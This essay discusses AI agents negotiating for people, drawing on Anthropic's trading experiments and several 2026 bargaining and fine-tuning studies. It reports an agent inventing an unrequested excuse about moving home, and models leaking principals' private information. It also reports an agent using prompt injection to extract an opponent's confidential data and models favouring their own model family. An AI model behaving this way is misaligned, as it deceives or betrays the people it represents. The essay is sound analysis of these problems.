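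Participants seem not to have noticed that the weaker model got them worse prices. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Complaints in opposite directions would cancel out in these averages, so some people may still have thought their deals unfair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The owner of a folding bike, like de Melo's phone sellers, doesn't know what a deal is worth to the buyer, so she may accept an unequal split that she would refuse if she could see it.

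Project Deal shows even less about the participant who wanted to seem nice. Anthropic compared aggressive instructions with all others, so it has no separate estimate for friendly ones. His goal was his coworkers' good opinion, which prices and sales don't measure and which one-shot games exclude as a motive.

### What a short chat can recover

Anthropic followed this with a more controlled experiment, *Project Swap* (24 September 2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent a Claude agent to trade on their behalf. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes. The agent put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as the person did.

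Ten books make 45 pairs, and a typical agent ordered about 27 of those pairs correctly, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But an agent choosing between two of the books would pick the wrong one about 39% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their participants, and less because of how the agents traded.

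The 61% measures how well an agent learned a person's taste in books, not whether it could learn how she would want to share them with others. People can usually describe the books they like, but few have thought about how much they would pay to avoid an unequal split. A language model could at least ask about an offer set by chance, or about money the proposer had earned, and the answers would help distinguish between the rival explanations for a refusal. But the model would have to identify the right questions, and hypothetical answers are weak evidence of what people do when money is at stake.

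Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal provides, because the researchers themselves varied the instructions. According to NDTV Profit, agents told to be ruthless did only slightly better than others, and the more cooperative agents sometimes took a book they wanted less so that everyone would get one.

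The small gap could mean that cooperating barely reduces a principal's payoff, or that the two instructions hardly changed what the agents did. Either way, the word "cooperative" doesn't specify how much of its principal's benefit an agent should give up. Suppose Ruth's agent can get her a book worth 8 to her and leave Tom with nothing, or get her one worth 6 and leave Tom one worth 5 to him. In Charness and Rabin's formula, Ruth would prefer the second result if her ρ, the weight on Tom's payoff when she is ahead, is above about 0.29. If she has only asked for cooperation, the model has to choose without being given her ρ, which could be 0.2 or 0.4, so its choice will imply a weight that neither Ruth nor a designer has set.

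### What models do when instructions run out

When instructions leave something open, the model falls back on habits from its training. In Project Deal, one agent apologised for a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Nobody had told it to make this up. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The excuse was harmless, but a principal might not want her agent to make up facts about her.

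*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic comparison of how models and people bargain. In the study, 216 people played a trading game in groups of three, and groups of language models then played from the same starting positions. The models were the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone. The value of the other colours varied by player, from $0.10 to $1.00, and each player knew only their own values. Players took turns proposing trades, which the other two could accept or refuse.

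In the version with three colours, the models achieved up to 62% of the largest possible total gain, and people achieved 59%. People proposed trades that looked fairer, but the other players were more likely to refuse them. GPT-4o proposed more cautious trades that left the other models a large gain, and they usually accepted.

An invented trade shows how similar totals can hide this difference. Suppose blue chips are worth $0.20 to Anna and $0.90 to Ben, and she offers him seven of them:

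| Anna's price for seven blue chips | Anna's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 green chips | $0.60 | $4.30 | $4.90 |
| 7 green chips | $2.10 | $2.80 | $4.90 |

The total is the same because the green chips only move money from Ben to Anna. A group in which everyone asks for too little can therefore earn as much as a group of fair or tough bargainers, and each player may get back from the others' proposals what she gives away in her own. Qian and colleagues never put people and models in the same group. A principal whose delegate makes such concessions to a person, or to a tougher program, may get nothing back.

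People do not seem eager to hand over their bargaining in this game. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played it three times, each time with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An advisor suggested a trade, a coach commented on the player's own proposal, and a delegate acted for the player. On every turn, players could ignore the help and play by themselves. The researchers' prompt let the model outperform human traders.

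Only 19% of participants liked the delegate best, compared with 44% for the advisor, but groups earned significantly more in total only when they had access to the delegate. The model's proposals created more joint gain than people's own in all three versions. However, people with an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to their usual way of trading.

Zhu and colleagues treat these changes as a loss, which is right if people misjudged what the trades were worth. But some may have changed a proposal because they thought it was improper. A delegate that ignores such objections earns more money by overriding its principal's view of fairness, and the experiment measured only the money. The researchers describe the changes as bringing proposals into line with "risk-averse social norms", a phrase that could cover both cases.

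Much of the benefit from delegates also went to other people. Players who were not using the model gained 21.6% more when others in their group delegated, but there is only suggestive evidence that the people who delegated gained. A good trade helps both sides, so this doesn't necessarily mean the delegates worked against their users. Still, a delegate that raises everyone's earnings could disappoint someone who wants to do better than the other players.

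A delegate may also treat the other side differently if the other side is a model. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, November 2026) tested whether five recent models behaved as if they cared about the welfare of other models. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most, followed by Kimi K3. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed more regard for instances of their own model family than for others. The study did not measure regard for the people whom models represent, so it doesn't show that a Claude buyer would concede more to a Claude seller. If one did, the seller's principal would profit from a preference that the buyer's principal never expressed and might not share.

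### Training a model on a chosen utility function

If a few sentences of instruction don't reliably change how a model bargains, a developer can change the model. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o cooperated too readily in standard games and barely reacted when the payoffs changed. They trained two new versions of it, one self-interested and one moral, as follows:

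1. They took three games: the ultimatum game, the trust game, and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first.
2. They calculated the best choices in these games for a player with each of two utility functions.
3. They wrote training examples containing these choices and the reasoning that led to them.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the examples, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to produce similar answers.

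The self-interested function counts only the agent's own payoff. The moral one, called *homo moralis*, comes from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, who published it in 2013. It combines self-interest with the question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In its basic form, an agent's utility is

U = (1 − κ) × payoff against the partner's actual strategy + κ × payoff if the partner used the agent's strategy,

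where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the moral question.

For example, suppose mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The agent is equally likely to move first or second, and its partner cooperates when moving first and returns cooperation when moving second. The agent earns most by cooperating when it moves first and defecting when it moves second, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 2 = 4. If the partner used the same strategy, the agent would average only (0 + 5) ÷ 2 = 2.5. If the agent returns cooperation instead, both averages are 3. It should return cooperation if 3 is more than (1 − κ) × 4 + κ × 2.5, which is true when κ is above 2/3.

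This kind of morality does not include a preference for equal shares. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be the dictator or the recipient in a dictator game over 100. It averages 50 whether everyone keeps all the money as dictator or everyone gives half. The moral term gives it no reason to share, unless extra money is worth less to someone who already has more. Nor does it give a responder any reason to refuse an offer of 20 in an ultimatum game, since refusing destroys money whichever role she has. A developer might describe a delegate trained on this function alone as moral, but it would keep everything as dictator and accept very low offers as responder.

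After training, both versions of GPT-4o made more consistent choices in the three games. Lu and colleagues then tested them in two situations outside their training, one of which was a set of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Both versions endorsed saving as many lives as possible, but when family members were at risk, the self-interested version became less willing to buy a car that would do so. The moral version gave the same answer whoever was in the car.

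In the second test, the models set prices for two competing firms over many rounds. The competitive benchmark in the table is the price at which neither firm could gain by changing only its own price.

| Model | Instructions that hinted at collusion | Instructions that stressed competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive benchmark |
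| Self-interested version | Moderately above the benchmark | At the benchmark |
| Moral version | Above the benchmark, but lowest of the three | Well below the benchmark |

The instructions changed the prices of all three models, but least for the moral version. The training clearly affected how the models behaved in a new situation, but it's doubtful that the moral version had learned the moral formula. Under that formula, each firm considers what would happen if both charged the same price. If the firms count only their own profits, this favours a price above the benchmark, because they earn most together at the monopoly price. Yet the moral version charged less than the self-interested one. Perhaps it had learned a more general idea of good conduct that includes customers.

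Customers would welcome the lower prices, but the firm that owns the delegate might not. One of the main attractions of a formula was that it makes the designer's choices explicit. But a model trained on examples calculated with a formula may follow a different rule in other situations, one that nobody wrote down.

### Training a model to hold out for its principal

Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) started from a similar complaint about untrained models but drew a different conclusion. In their August paper, *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, they found that even the most capable models often gave up a contested position after a little resistance and could reveal their principal's private information without being asked. They blame the way developers train assistants to be open, agreeable and keen to reach a consensus.

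Their method, SocialRL, uses reinforcement learning. The model negotiates with a counterpart and usually gets a score only at the end. Training makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely. The team trained a small model with about 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including dividing items, haggling over second-hand goods, negotiating a job and scheduling meetings. As a buyer, it opened below its target price in 3% of negotiations before training and 78% afterwards. A version trained for all six tasks had an average utility of 0.627, about the same as the much larger GPT-4.1 (0.625), GPT-5.1 (0.619) and GPT-5.2 (0.613).

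The effects of training carried over mainly to tasks with a similar structure, and training on tasks unlike the rest didn't carry over at all. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to haggle over a bike will represent someone well in every other negotiation. In the same study, predicting the other side's next move was a better guide to results than working out its preferences.

Lu's moral model and Hua's negotiator would treat the same seller differently. Suppose a man selling a desk reveals that he needs money today and would take 110, although the usual price is 160. A delegate trained to get as much as possible for its principal should offer little more than 110. One trained to consider what would happen if everyone took advantage of people in need might offer more, even if the principal would rather keep the money. Some limits, such as a duty not to lie to the seller,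 may hold whatever the principal wants, but a duty to pay him more than he would accept is much harder to defend.

The principal can tell either delegate how generous to be, but both of Anthropic's experiments suggest that the choice of model affects the result more than her instructions do. If so, whoever trains the model decides much of how generous its users' delegates will be, even when those users disagree with each other.

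Making delegates less agreeable need not make them less fair. A model that gives way whenever someone pushes will give most to the people who push hardest. If two sellers have the same costs, the one who refuses three times gets a better price than the one who refuses once, which is not fair under any theory discussed so far. Hua and colleagues want delegates to be selective about what they disclose, which is compatible with honesty. But a model trained to raise a score will be fair or honest only to the extent that the score, or some rule outside it, requires this.

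The designer therefore still needs something like a utility function, because she has to decide what the score measures. If it measures only price and delivery time, the trained model will fail to account for fairness, just as the desk buyer's original program did, however fluently it explains its offers.

### Norms for agents on both sides

Developers could also set rules for how all agents treat each other. In October 2026, NDTV Profit relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers represent their clients while honouring fair outcomes. The *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company was reportedly considering "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It was also reportedly considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance, and how it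 should judge whether another agent is reliable without growing ever more suspicious.

The comparison with lawyers fits the idea that a delegate should serve its principal within limits she cannot remove. It is less clear what those limits should be. People might agree on a rule against false statements, but a rule requiring fair outcomes would revive Ruth and Tom's dispute.

Asking the user more often would help when her instructions don't cover a situation. The agents in Project Deal never checked with anyone, and Anthropic does not recommend using agents that way outside an experiment. But Zhu and colleagues' participants gave up some of the possible gains when they made the final decision themselves. A user who wants her own sense of fairness to govern each deal might accept that loss, while one who mainly wants money might prefer not to be asked.

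Another suggestion is to give agents digitally signed documents that verify a user's instructions, her aims and the rules her agent must follow. This could make strategic delegation easier because the other side could check the agent's instructions, but only if the document also stopped the user from changing them later. She would also need to be careful about what the document revealed, since a proposer who knew the lowest offer she would accept would offer little more than that.

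Signed instructions might also help with a weakness that formulas don't have. No message from a seller can change the weights in the desk buyer's formula, but a language model receives both its principal's wishes and the other side's messages as text, and may mistake one for the other. In prompt injection, someone hides commands in a message so that the model will obey them. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and in one of them an agent used this technique to try to get confidential information from its opponent.

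Norms of conduct would not remove the advantage of having a better model. Even when two agents are both polite and truthful, one can get $65 for a bike that the other would sell for $38. Vaccaro told the *Financial Times* that AI negotiators could help people who can't afford a professional, but could also widen inequality if only the rich had the best ones.

One way to reduce this advantage is to change the market so that skill at haggling matters less. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider auctions as a way for AI agents to divide resources fairly. Suppose two agents send sealed bids for the folding bike, and the higher bidder gets it but pays the lower bid. If the bike is worth 70 to one principal and 50 to the other, each agent does best to bid its principal's value, and the first principal gets the bike for 50 no matter how well either agent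 haggles. But her agent still needs to find out that the bike is worth 70 to her, and after five minutes of conversation it may not be able to predict even which of two books she would rather read.
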